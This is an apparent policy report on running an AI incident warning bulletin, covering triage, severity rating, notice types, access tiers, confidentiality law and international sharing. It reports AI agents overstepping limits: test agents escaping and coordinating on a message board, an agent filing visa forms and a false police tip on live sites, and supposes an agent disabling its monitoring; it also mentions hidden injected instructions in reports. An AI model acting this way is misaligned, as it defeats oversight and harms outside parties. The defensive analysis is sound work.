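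By eleven, two more pharmacies have written in, and the analyst must decide whether their reports are duplicates. The three leaks are separate but share one underlying vulnerability, so they need one notice. The operator should still keep all three reports, because together they show how far the problem has spread. CISA has the same difficulty with cyberattacks, and in November it changed its incident form partly to help analysts spot linked ones (Pogorelec, 2026, *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*). CISA now also asks for details that follow MITRE's ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). A shared vocabulary makes reports easier to match, but ATT&CK would not help with the visa applications, which had no attacker.

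Verification is harder for AI than for ordinary software because a model may respond differently each time. If the phrase works one time in ten, an analyst who tries it five times has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing nothing. The analyst would need 29 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once. A failure to reproduce the leak therefore doesn't refute the report, and it means little without the number of attempts. The operator must also choose how much proof to require. For an urgent alert, three independent reports and a screenshot should be enough, while an advisory can wait for logs or for a test on dummy records.

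The severity rating then determines how quickly the remaining steps happen. An analyst can rate the harm so far (to a few patients' privacy) or the harm that could follow at forty pharmacies. Rating only the harm so far makes most early warnings look trivial.

Next, someone calls the assistant's developer, and the operator has to decide whether to do this before warning anyone else. In the comments that Anderson describes, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance favours telling the developer first when there is evidence that it will take the report seriously and mitigate the problem. Otherwise, the Alliance wants an adjudicating body to decide whether to publish without warning the developer. The developer in this case might get three hours to correct facts, but not to approve the text. Operators often let such a deadline slip because the developer is "still investigating". Embargoes on technical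 details are a separate matter. When the developer reports the problem itself, as with an agent that escaped from a test, someone should call the owner of the system the agent entered.

The draft should open by telling readers to turn off the assistant's access to customer accounts and then check the logs. Technical people tend to start with the history of the event, but a busy pharmacist may stop reading before reaching the instructions. The main choice in drafting is what to leave out, including, in this case, the phrase itself.

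Two people should approve an urgent alert, the analyst and an editor on duty. Organisations tend to add another approver after each embarrassing error. If five people in turn each take four working hours to read a draft, the alert goes out two and a half working days late. Lawyers can approve the template in advance. The Alliance also wants an editorial process that outsiders can hold to account, and a log of who changed what would help with that.

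When releasing a notice, the operator can either tell everyone at once or first tell those who can fix the problem. Either way, it should send the notice directly to people instead of only posting it on a web page, and use a format that their software can match against a list of products they use.

On Wednesday the developer finds that an older version of the assistant leaks too. The operator should issue version 2 of the notice, put the change at the top and send it to everyone who got version 1. If it edited the page without telling anyone, some pharmacies would still believe they were safe. If the whole report had turned out to be false, the operator would withdraw the notice but leave its number and the reason online, so that pharmacies would know they could turn the assistant back on.

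### The fields of an entry

Each notice is based on an entry in the operator's records. The entry can start with gaps, but staff need to know which ones to fill.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| System and version | The model, the product built on it, and the tools and permissions it had |
| Who directed the action | The operator, a user, an attacker, nobody, or not yet known |
| What failed | The limit or safeguard that failed, and whatever finally stopped the event |
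| Evidence kept | Logs, prompts and screenshots, who holds them and until when |
| Harm | What has happened, and separately what could plausibly happen next |
| Exposure | Who else uses the system or runs a similar one |
| Dates | When it happened, when someone detected it, when they told others |
| Action | What each type of recipient should do |
| Confidence | Which facts the operator has checked and which come from one source |

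The evidence field is urgent because companies delete logs. Hoefer notes that the federal guidance calls for keeping tamper-resistant logs and reconstructing what the agents did. But in November NIST still listed evidence collection as an area for future work, so an operator will have to write its own instructions on what to keep.

Three existing formats cover much of this, each shaped by its original purpose. The OECD published a common reporting framework in February 2025 so that countries could compare incidents. It has 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory, and covers the type of harm, the people affected and the industry well. The Alliance runs the AI Vulnerability Database, which links a weakness to a named model and developer, classifies it under security, ethics or performance, and can hold test results. MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in October 2024, collects reports and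 passes anonymised versions to participating organisations. It grew out of ATLAS, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

| Format | Best suited to | What a warning bulletin would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| OECD framework | Comparing harms between countries and industries | Instructions for recipients, and who holds the evidence |
| AI Vulnerability Database | Flaws and evaluation findings | The sequence and dates of a particular event |
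| MITRE's AI Incident Sharing | Attacks on AI systems | A way to describe failures with no attacker |

A new bulletin should reuse existing formats rather than invent a fourth complete one. It could take its description of harm from the OECD, link to a vulnerability entry where one exists, use ATLAS terms for attacks, and add only the missing fields. CSET found that relying on separate state or industry guidelines will probably produce inconsistent data, and recommended a standard set of information with allowances for each sector's own rules. The operator should require very little on the first day, because a technician who has to complete 29 boxes may give up on the form.

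### Three dates in the Philadelphia case

The false tip to the Philadelphia police shows why the date field needs at least three parts. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote "I may have information regarding this case" and left the name and contact fields empty, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The police had nobody to call, so only Anthropic was likely to discover where the tip came from.

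| | Philadelphia police tip | Australian Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | July | 18 June |
| Detection | Late September | About a month before notification |
| Notification | Early October | 10 September |
| Longest delay | Before detection | Before detection, but with a month lost afterwards |

Nearly all the delay in Philadelphia came before Anthropic knew anything, so a stricter reporting rule would have saved a week or two at most. Better monitoring of its test agents could have saved the rest. In the Medicare case, a rule requiring prompt notice could have saved about a month. An entry with a single "incident date" would hide this difference and make it impossible to check whether a legal deadline that runs from discovery was met.

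The operator should add a fourth date, when it sent the notice. The delay between notification and sending is the only one for which the operator is wholly responsible.

### Why software severity scores fit AI badly

Security teams usually rate a vulnerability with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which produces a number from 0 to 10. The base score combines how easy the attack is (for example, whether it works over a network or needs a password) with how much it lets an attacker read data, change it or block access to it (confidentiality, integrity and availability).

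Many AI failures don't damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three types of damage that CVSS rates. NIST describes incidents of misuse and malfunction as harm "aside from compromise of security properties". If an assistant tells a customer to take a double dose of painkillers, all three are rated "none", and the CVSS formula gives a score of zero. The latest version of CVSS has a supplementary label for physical safety, but it doesn't change the base score.

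The score also assumes that the weakness is in a fixed piece of software. But the same model is far more dangerous when it can submit prescriptions than when it can only discuss them, so a single score for the model would be wrong for some users.

Experts disagree about the severity of even an ordinary AI vulnerability. Microsoft gave the email vulnerability in its Copilot assistant a score of 9.3, while the National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. ASIS, an association of security professionals, warns that one professional may rate an incident as medium-impact and another may rate it as high-impact, even when both have the same detailed descriptions.

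The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* is an existing scale for AI harms. It covers 13 kinds of harm, including psychological harm and financial loss, with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. A language model applies the scale to reports in the AI Incident Database. The tracker reports that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two human experts agree with each other, but advises treating the patterns as indicative. The scale is good for digests but less useful for deciding what to send out today, because it rates the harm that reports describe. It would probably rate the visa applications as negligible for nearly every kind of harm.

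In their federal guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA mention two factors that affect the severity of a control incident: what the agent did without instruction, and how much it affected internal or external systems. They don't set severity levels or weights, and they leave a common score for future work. Operators would most like help comparing an agent that quietly disabled its monitoring with one that broke a public website, but the agencies don't explain how to do this.

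Until a common scale exists, a bulletin could use a much cruder one that rates the next event instead of the last.

| Worst plausible result elsewhere | Few others exposed | Many others exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Limited and easy to undo | Digest | Advisory |
| Serious or hard to undo | Advisory | Urgent alert |

The prescription leak and the Hugging Face breach belong in the bottom right corner, and the visa applications in the top right. Two analysts should rate each report separately, which takes a few minutes, and discuss it only if they disagree. The grid leaves out a lot of detail, and people will argue about what "serious" means. But a finer scale would give them more boundaries to argue over, and the operator needs an answer within a few hours.

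Companies will argue about the rating too. Adaptive Capacity Labs' *What does the term severity mean, in the context of incidents* describes managers using severe incidents to win attention and staff, and customer contracts that tie refunds to the severity level. If hospitals start writing the bulletin's ratings into their contracts, a developer could lose money over a one-word rating. The operator should ask people not to use the ratings that way, though some still will, and should publish a one-sentence reason for each rating.

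### Four kinds of notice

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long separated notices that inform from notices that demand an answer. Its *information notices* pass on experience from one plant to others. Operators should consider whether the problem applies to them, but they don't have to reply. Its *bulletins* deal with more urgent matters and require a written response. (In the commission's usage a bulletin is a single notice, not a whole service.)

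The Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio shows how information notices and bulletins work together. In early March 2002, workers there found that leaking boric acid had eaten a football-sized cavity into the reactor's steel lid. Only a lining about a centimetre thick was holding back the pressure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sent other plants an information notice on 12 March, before it fully understood the failure. On 18 March it issued a bulletin giving operators of similar reactors 15 days to report on the condition of their lids.

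An AI bulletin could use four kinds of notice. The time limits here are suggestions.

| Notice | When to use it | What recipients should do | Time to release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent alert | Serious, widespread, and there is something to do | Act now | Same day |
| Advisory | There is something to do, but hours don't matter | Make a change or a check by a stated date | Three working days |
| Information notice | The problem may recur, but the remedy is unclear | Consider whether it applies to them | Two weeks |
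| Digest | Useful mainly as part of a pattern | Read it when they have time | Monthly |

The grid above applies when a remedy exists. If nobody knows of one, it is more honest to send an information notice than an alert that ends with "remain vigilant". The notice can still be worth sending quickly. An information notice would have been the right kind to send if OpenAI had reported its agents' message board in May.

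The bulletin's operator could not compel a reply, as the nuclear regulator can, but it could put three buttons at the bottom of each alert: affected, not affected, and not checked yet. Even if only a third of recipients answered, the operator would know more about exposure than it did when it wrote the alert. The operator will be tempted to mark every alert urgent, because nobody will blame it for exaggerating until recipients stop reading the alerts.

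### A sample entry

The visa applications make a good example because the facts are public and the damage was small. The counts come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). The first two recommended actions adapt the federal key practices.

This entry is illustrative. No bulletin has issued it, and the identifier is invented.

| Field | Entry |
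|---|---|
| Identifier | EXAMPLE-2026-0001, version 1 |
| Kind of notice | Advisory |
| Summary | An AI agent under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a real government website after a practice copy failed to load |
| System and version | Anthropic model with access to the live web; exact version to confirm with the developer |
| Who directed the action | Nobody. The agent's task was to complete the practice form. No sign of an attacker |
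| Category | Probable control incident. The State Department says its systems were never compromised |
| What failed | The practice page did not load, and no control kept the agent off the real site |
| Occurrence | One application in May 2026 and 19 in August |
| Detection | To confirm with the developer |
| Notification | By 9 October 2026, when Anthropic made the case public |
| Evidence kept | To confirm: the agent's transcripts, its web traffic, and the department's copies of the forms |
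| Harm so far | None known beyond staff time. The department had processed none of the applications |
| Plausible harm elsewhere | False official records, wasted investigations, orders or payments that are hard to reverse |
| Exposure | Any organisation whose test agents can reach live websites; number unknown |
| Action for those who test agents | Allow only listed websites. Send that traffic through a monitored gateway. Instruct agents to stop if a practice page fails. Search logs since May for forms sent to outside sites |
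| Action for those who run public forms | Look for batches of incomplete submissions. Publish an address for reports about AI agents |
| Confidence | High for the number of applications; low for why the agent continued |
| Next update | When the developer confirms the version and the detection date |

The entry is good enough to send with three fields still marked "to confirm", because filling them in would not change the advice. Waiting for the exact model version would be a mistake, since the weakness was mostly in the test setup and other developers' agents could do the same thing.

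Nineteen of the applications came roughly three months after the first. Someone who noticed the May application at the time could have prevented the rest without a bulletin, but an advisory in June might also have led other companies to check their own logs.

The entry names the State Department because the case is already public. Anthropic left some of the other affected bodies unnamed at their request, according to IANS. An operator can do the same with little loss to readers, because a description such as "a city police department" is enough for someone deciding whether to block live websites.

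### How many analysts it takes

The AI Incident Database gives a rough idea of the workload. It accepted 6,173 reports in eight years, or about 772 a year. Anyone can submit a report, and people review them all. The current volume is probably higher than that average, but many of the reports are news articles about the same few events, so they are quicker to check than first-hand reports.

Suppose a bulletin receives 772 reports a year and its analysts spend an average of six hours on each, including phone calls, for a total of 4,632 hours. After holidays, training and meetings, an analyst has perhaps 1,500 hours a year for casework. That works out to 3.1 analysts, so a team of four could handle the reports with some time to spare.

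AI tools also make it much easier to write reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports of security bugs after receiving many worthless AI-written submissions. The table below shows how the team of four would be affected if submissions grew fivefold, to 3,860 a year. The effect depends heavily on what the 3,088 extra reports are like.

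| Extra reports | Hours needed a year | Analysts needed | Backlog after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,632 | 3.1 | None |
| Obviously worthless, half an hour each | 6,176 | 4.1 | Under two weeks' work |
| Worthless but convincing, two hours each | 10,808 | 7.2 | Almost ten months' work |
| Genuine, six hours each | 23,160 | 15.4 | Almost three years' work |

The backlog is worst when the tools work well and the reports are genuine. The team then clears 1,000 reports a year and falls behind by 2,860, or 55 a week. If staff read them in order of arrival, a report received on the last day of the year would wait almost three years. As AI systems get better at finding flaws, this becomes more likely than a flood of worthless reports.

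The operator can avoid the worst of this by sorting reports before reading them in full. Spending ten minutes on each report the day it arrives would take about 640 hours a year, less than half of one analyst's time. The analyst could then handle urgent reports first, and the rest could wait or go straight into the digest. Language models can help by finding duplicates and suggesting categories. But someone who wants to suppress a report could hide instructions to the model in a submission, so a person should check anything the model marks for discarding.

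Answering the phone takes staff time on top of the casework. A year has 8,760 hours, so keeping one analyst at a desk day and night would take about six people, more than all the casework in the first row requires. A small operator should have staff on call at night instead.

NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, put off such choices and built up a backlog. By March 2025, about a year after cutting back its analysis, it had returned to roughly its earlier pace, but submissions had risen by 32% in 2024 and the backlog was still growing. In 2025 its staff analysed nearly 42,000 entries, more than in any previous year, but still couldn't keep up with submissions.

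In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every vulnerability. It now prioritises those that attackers are known to be exploiting, then those in software that federal agencies use or that the government classes as critical. It moved most of the old backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled". The rule is sensible, but security teams had spent two years not knowing which entries NIST would ever analyse. An AI bulletin should publish its order of priority on the day it opens, including which reports it won't fully investigate when it is busy.

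### When to wait for an outside investigation

An outside investigation can reveal things that a developer missed or preferred to leave out, but it takes weeks. Federal agencies now encourage developers to work with independent auditors. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports criticism that OpenAI and Anthropic rely too heavily on a few small research groups, such as METR and Redwood Research, including in their response to the Hugging Face hack. The critics ask why the companies don't use established incident response firms. Those firms know break-ins well, but few have much experience working out why an AI agent did something. A team drawn from both research groups and incident response firms would address both concerns.

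METR's work on the breach shows what an investigation can add to a first alert. An alert in July could have warned other developers that test agents had escaped through a shared software tool and advised them to check their own copies. METR's finding that the agents had coordinated on a message board means developers also need advice to look for places where agents can leave each other messages, even if the software is fully patched. A developer who acted only on the first alert could have fixed the tool and still missed agents coordinating this way.

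Holding the alert would still have been wrong. OpenAI published its detailed findings 36 days after it identified its models as the cause. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 organisations were running similar tests and each had a 1% chance per week of a similar break-in. Over five weeks, they could expect a total of 1.5 break-ins. An incomplete alert that prevented half of them would be worth sending, provided the operator issued a second version once the investigators finished.

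So the bulletin should usually issue the warning without waiting for the full explanation. An investigation is worth commissioning when the remedy depends on an unknown cause, when the only account comes from a company with a lot to lose, or when the event was bad enough that a wrong explanation would mislead a whole industry. The visa applications meet none of these conditions, because blocking the agent from live websites works whatever the reason for its behavior.

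Warnings that could themselves hurt people are an exception. If the operator has only one report that an AI system in emergency rooms is misjudging heart attacks, telling every hospital to switch it off could leave staff without a tool they depend on. The operator could reasonably wait a day for an independent test and meanwhile ask hospitals to have a doctor check each result.

Investigators will need access to the logs and some help reading them. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor models under test, because there is too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the federal agencies caution against relying on AI monitors alone. An outside team reviewing the records of 1,200 agents would also have to use AI tools, and should read a random sample by hand to see what the tools missed.

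## Who may see what: access tiers and confidentiality

Investigators who read an AI developer's logs may find customers' messages, working passwords and details of an unreleased model. The forty pharmacies waiting for a warning about their AI assistant need none of that. The bulletin's operator has to decide who sees which parts of each entry.

Access should depend on what a person can do with the information. A pharmacist needs to know which assistant to switch off, while the assistant's developer needs the exact phrase that makes it leak. Four access tiers would cover most cases:

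- *Operator and investigators:* the analysts on the case and any outside team helping them.
- *Affected developers and defenders:* people who can fix the problem or protect a system that has it.
- *Vetted researchers and agencies:* people who study patterns or write guidance, and can usually wait.
- *The public.*

The entry for the prescription leak might look like this to each of them.

| | Operator and investigators | Affected developers and defenders | Vetted researchers and agencies | Public |
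|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reported it | Name and phone number, until the questions end | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Product and version | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, after pharmacies have had a day to switch it off |
| The phrase | Yes | Developer only | After a fix, for a stated project | No |
| Patients' data | A redacted screenshot | Each pharmacy sees its own patients' | None | None |
| Cause | Working theories | What to check | Full analysis after the fix | A short summary |
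| Advice | All versions | Cut access to accounts, search the logs | Same as defenders | Ask your pharmacy whether the leak affected you |

The operator withholds the phrase from pharmacies because a secret shared with many recipients is likely to leak. If each recipient independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance of a leak is about 1% with ten recipients, 39% with 500 and over 99% with 5,000. When writing to thousands of defenders, the operator should assume that an attacker will read the notice too.

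Membership of a tier should last for a single entry, because a hospital may be a defender in one case and an ordinary member of the public in the next. Researchers need vetting for their project, security and conflicts of interest, but developers should not be able to veto which researchers get access or what those researchers publish. Gekker and colleagues recommend adapting personnel vetting for people with access to sensitive AI capabilities, and the operator could reuse such a scheme. An agency that can penalise the company should get only the public version and use its own legal powers to obtain anything else.

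### The Traffic Light Protocol

Security teams already have a common system, the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), for marking how widely a message may be shared. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol, whose current version dates from August 2022. The sender chooses a label, and CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022) explains who may see a message under each one.

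| Label | Who may see it | Possible use in the prescription leak |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Only the individuals who received it | The technician's name |
| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The phrase, sent to the developer |
| TLP:AMBER | The same people, plus the organisation's clients who need to know | Early instructions, sent to a firm that handles security for several pharmacies |
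| TLP:GREEN | The recipient's community, but not through public channels | Advice on searching logs, for all healthcare security teams |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | The public notice |

These rules have some awkward results for AI. "Clients" means people who receive cybersecurity services from the recipient, so a pharmacy that gets an AMBER notice about its AI assistant may not forward it to the company that built the assistant. CISA's guide says the same of a firm forwarding a notice to its website or payment supplier. If a GREEN notice doesn't define its community, recipients should assume it means the cyber defence community, which may leave out pharmacists and AI safety researchers. The managers of an ISAC may pass an AMBER notice to their members, but need the sender's permission to pass on an AMBER+STRICT one.

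The sender can fix most of this with a caveat, such as "You may share this with the assistant's supplier." Phone calls need more care, because listeners should treat anything said without a label as CLEAR. An analyst should open each call by saying that everything in it is RED until both sides agree otherwise.

TLP is a convention, so it doesn't override freedom-of-information laws, and nobody faces a legal penalty just for ignoring a label. Under the White House's *Federal Government Use of the Traffic Light Protocol* (2024), agencies follow the labels only when existing law and policy allow it. US-CERT, the federal response team that is now part of CISA, said that TLP does not apply to classified information. The labels restrict who may read a message but not how readers use it, so a company that lawfully receives a rival's notice could use it to improve its own product. The operator should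 therefore have recipients of anything above GREEN sign an agreement that covers both who may read a notice and how they may use it.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

*Trade secrets* need protection from competitors, because a report may describe how a developer trains or monitors an unreleased model. The operator can leak these details by accident. If its staff use a chatbot hosted by OpenAI to sort reports from Anthropic, they are sending Anthropic's secrets to a competitor, so they should run any such tool on the operator's own machines.

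*Personal data* needs protection from nearly everyone, including the operator. The analyst can confirm the prescription leak from a screenshot with the patient's name blacked out. Agents' logs are a worse problem because they can mix users' messages with passwords and model details. The operator should therefore ask for an extract before asking for the full logs.

*Security details* need protection from attackers, and the most hazardous ones require a release schedule of their own.

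Different reporters need their identities hidden from different people. A company that reports an event mostly worries about being identified by regulators, customers and journalists, while an employee who reports a near miss against the company's wishes worries about being identified by the company. If only four people saw the log, the company can guess who reported it from the operator's first question. The analyst should find out how many people know about the event before contacting the company, and sometimes wait for a second source.

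Embarrassment to a company is not a reason to withhold information. Lawyers often mark every page of a document "confidential", which doesn't help the operator decide what to withhold. The form should ask the company to mark the specific sentences that would cause harm if shared and describe the harm.

### Public-records law and its gaps

Anyone can request a federal agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). Four of the Act's nine exemptions could matter to a bulletin that an agency holds.

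| Exemption | What it could protect | The gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3: another law requires secrecy | Information covered by a cybersecurity or infrastructure law | Reports that fall outside those laws |
| 4: trade secrets and confidential commercial information | A developer's account of its model and its failure | A customer's account, which may not be commercial |
| 6: personal privacy | Names of patients and individual reporters | Names of companies |
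| 7: law enforcement records | Confidential sources | A bulletin that keeps out of enforcement may not qualify |

The fourth exemption in the Freedom of Information Act would be companies' main protection against disclosure. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The operator should therefore put that promise on the intake form.

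The Freedom of Information Act has no general exemption for dangerous technical information. Agencies used to withhold some of it under an exemption for internal personnel rules, but the Supreme Court ended that in *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a case about maps and data on explosives at a naval base.

The Protected Critical Infrastructure Information programme, which CISA runs under a 2002 law, offers much stronger protection. A company must submit the information voluntarily and ask for protection. If CISA accepts it, the public can't get it through federal or state records requests. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it can go to prison for up to a year. The law also lets the government issue warnings based on protected information if it conceals the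 source, which is very close to what a bulletin does.

However, the information must concern the security of critical infrastructure, such as an attack on it or its ability to withstand one. A report of an AI agent breaking into a hospital's scheduling system fits well, but a report of an agent filling in visa forms on a public website probably doesn't. Healthcare counts as critical infrastructure, but a chatbot that recommends a double dose of painkillers doesn't threaten a hospital's security. The 2015 information-sharing Act has its own exemption from records requests, but it is similarly focused on cyber attacks. An AI bulletin is most needed for reports that no other service takes, and those reports would therefore have the weakest protection.

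Congress could pass a short law exempting the bulletin's reports from FOIA. To qualify for FOIA's third exemption, a secrecy law enacted since 2009 must cite that exemption explicitly, so a vague promise of confidentiality would not be enough. Until Congress passes such a law, having a nonprofit hold the reports would help, because FOIA generally doesn't cover a private body's own files. It can still cover copies the nonprofit gives to an agency and records the nonprofit manages for one. A court could also order the nonprofit to hand over a report.

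### How five developers lose their anonymity

Removing names works in aviation because many thousands of pilots could have written any given report. Suppose instead that there are five frontier developers, and one tells the bulletin that its model phoned strangers during a test. The operator drafts a notice without a name: "A developer found that a model it released in October had phoned members of the public during testing." In this invented example, these facts about the five companies are public.

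| Developer | Released a model in October? | Does the model make phone calls? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | Yes |
| E | No | No |

The month narrows the possible companies to A and B, and the phone calls narrow them to A, C and D, so anyone who combines the two can identify A. Identifying one company out of five takes only log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, or a little more than two yes-or-no answers, while identifying one pilot out of 500,000 takes about 19 bits.

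The operator has a few ways to make the public notice less revealing.

| Change | What it achieves | What it costs the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Coarser wording: "in 2026, a model contacted people outside the company" | Could describe all five, if all their models can send messages | A developer doesn't learn that it should check its phone tool |
| Grouping: one notice about similar events at A, C and D | Even a reader who knows the three companies can't tell which event was whose | If such reports arrive every two months, the first one waits four months |
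| Delay: publish in April, without the release month, after B and E have added phone calls | Could describe all five | Six months with no public warning |

Each of these protects less than it seems to. In the grouped notice, C knows which event was its own, so it has only two candidates for the phone calls. A reader who knows only that three of the five companies had incidents can still assign each a 60% chance of being involved. Journalists can also ask all five companies, and if four truthfully deny it, the fifth is identified. Developers could agree never to comment on whether a notice concerns them, but a company that wasn't involved has a strong incentive to break that agreement.

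From 2027, California's SB 53 requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to produce an annual report with anonymised and combined information about critical safety incidents. If there are only two incidents in a year, combining them won't hide much.

Only the public version should use the blurred wording, because defenders should already have the useful details. The phone tool should appear in the defenders' notice on the first day, even though the other four developers will probably guess who reported it. The operator should tell frontier developers in advance that it can promise discretion but not anonymity. If a public draft could describe fewer than three companies, the operator should show it to the company that reported and let it choose between coarser wording and being named. Some companies would rather be named, because reporting their own mistake looks better than having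 journalists expose it.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

Frontier developers already share some findings without involving the public or the government. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member firms had signed a voluntary agreement to share information. The Forum has tried it out among six companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement covers three categories:

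- *Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws*, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data.
- *Threats*, meaning attempts to get into or manipulate frontier models. Members can share information about the attackers and their methods.
- *Capabilities of concern*, which could cause large-scale harm. Examples include help with biological weapons, offensive hacking, and models' ability to act autonomously.

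According to the Forum's issue brief, recipients may use what they learn only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. A national bulletin should copy this rule, since TLP has no equivalent.

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum plans to extend the sharing to other frontier developers and to build channels with governments. It says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member firms but gives no figures.

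An online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, notes that the Forum's full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't see how the Forum would enforce it, if at all. The commenter is still fairly hopeful, because a company's lawyers may let it share sensitive safety research with other laboratories that they wouldn't let it publish.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) faced the same difficulty on a larger scale in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which scored 16 companies on commitments from 2023 that included sharing information about risks. The average score was 53%, and the Forum's six members took the top six places. But the scores come from what companies had published by the end of 2024, before the Forum's agreement, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may lack the authority to reveal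 what it has shared with others. A low score could therefore mean that a company did nothing or that it did the work in private.

The Forum keeps the agreement separate from mandatory reporting. If OpenAI tells the other five members about a break-in, it must still file a report with California when the event meets the state's definition. The Forum wants companies to share near misses and early warning signs mainly on a voluntary basis, because it argues that broad reporting duties would discourage them from raising these at all. That may be true, but defenders outside the group, such as hospitals, don't hear about near misses that only the six companies discuss. The bulletin's operators should ask the Forum to pass on a version of this information that those defenders can use.

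### Antitrust

Regular exchanges of private information between competitors can raise antitrust concerns. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, and a court may treat an exchange of prices or business plans as evidence of such an agreement. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause a problem, because the information is usually technical and unlike prices or business plans. The 2015 Act's antitrust exemption gives firmer protection than that statement, but it covers only cyber threat indicators.

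AI safety findings can reveal more about a company's business plans than a list of malicious web addresses does. Suppose a developer reports, "Our next model fails the biological weapons test, so we have moved the launch to March." The failed test is a safety finding, but competitors could use the launch date to work out how long they have to win the developer's customers. The operator should delete the date before anyone else sees the report.

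Recipients' responses to a notice can carry more legal risk than the exchange itself. If five developers read a notice about phone calls and each decides separately to restrict its phone tool, that is ordinary caution, but if they meet and agree that none of them will offer phone calls until next year, a court could see it as an agreement not to compete, whatever their motives. So notices should recommend checks, and each company should decide alone how to respond. A neutral operator helps because rivals don't have to talk to each other, but an illegal agreement is still illegal if it's made through an intermediary.

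If a plan is harder to judge, the operator can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. In October 2014, the department issued a favourable letter to CyberPoint, a firm planning a platform for sharing information on cyber threats. A favourable letter doesn't stop private parties from suing.

If companies take these precautions, antitrust law is a poor reason to withhold reports, though it remains a reason to edit them carefully. A company that cites antitrust law when asked about a leak from its own AI assistant probably has another reason for not answering.

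### Foreign governments as recipients

Foreign bodies that own an affected system should get the defenders' version of a notice as soon as anyone else does. Services Australia, for example, needed a warning in June 2026 because an AI agent had entered its portal, just as an American agency would have needed one in the same position. Deciding what to share with other foreign governments is harder, particularly when they could exploit an unfixed weakness themselves.

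In September the United States started setting up a channel for sharing information about AI incidents with China, the hardest recipient to share it with. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US had proposed a "notification mechanism" to China for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). Six days later, after a summit in Washington, both governments said they would set up a channel (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Bessent told *The Axios Show* that the talks had covered uncontrolled AI agents and non-state groups using AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). He thought an incident in which the Chinese model Kimi sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic had helped persuade Beijing that the technology was powerful.

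The White House refers to the channel as covering "SI incidents", while the Chinese State Council refers to "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The missing details matter more than this difference in wording. In mid-November, public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

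The bulletin shouldn't feed this channel automatically, because a company that reports in confidence to a neutral operator has not agreed to share its report with the Chinese government. If an AI worm were spreading across American and Chinese networks, however, Chinese defenders would need to know how to recognize and block it. They would not need details of an unfixed flaw in an American model. The operator could prepare a version for containment that leaves out such details and all company names, and officials could decide whether to send it. They should agree on the template before an emergency, since lawyers who first see it during one will probably want to remove too much.

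In the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November, six countries and ten companies promised to share alerts about serious incidents. The signatories include France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the US, China, Google or Meta, as The Next Web reported that month. The call sets no deadlines. An American developer could therefore keep its promise by alerting the French government while an American hospital with the same problem receives no warning. The bulletin should ask signatories to send it any alert on the same day they share it with each other.

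### Confidentiality, its critics and an expiry date

Companies argue that they will report candidly only if the reports stay confidential. The Forum believes that sharing quickly becomes less valuable when participants fear penalties, lawsuits or the loss of a competitive advantage. Aviation's experience with confidential reporting supports this argument.

Critics answer that a closed bulletin would protect companies from the public. Patients can't avoid a pharmacy assistant if they don't know it leaks, and voters can't judge whether the government is being too soft on its developer. Companies can also cite their participation as proof of responsibility when nobody outside can see what they contributed. Wang and colleagues similarly argue that voluntary commitments can give the illusion of action, and they want the public to be able to verify them.

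Most industries can solve this fairly easily by publishing what happened and hiding who reported it. With five frontier developers, publishing what happened often reveals who reported it, so either the public has to accept a vaguer notice or the company has to accept less protection. The companies' argument justifies secrecy only for a while, so a sensible compromise is to give each kind of secrecy an expiry date. The periods below are suggestions.

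| Information | Default | Who can extend it |
|---|---|---|
| That an event happened, and its general type | Public within 90 days | Nobody |
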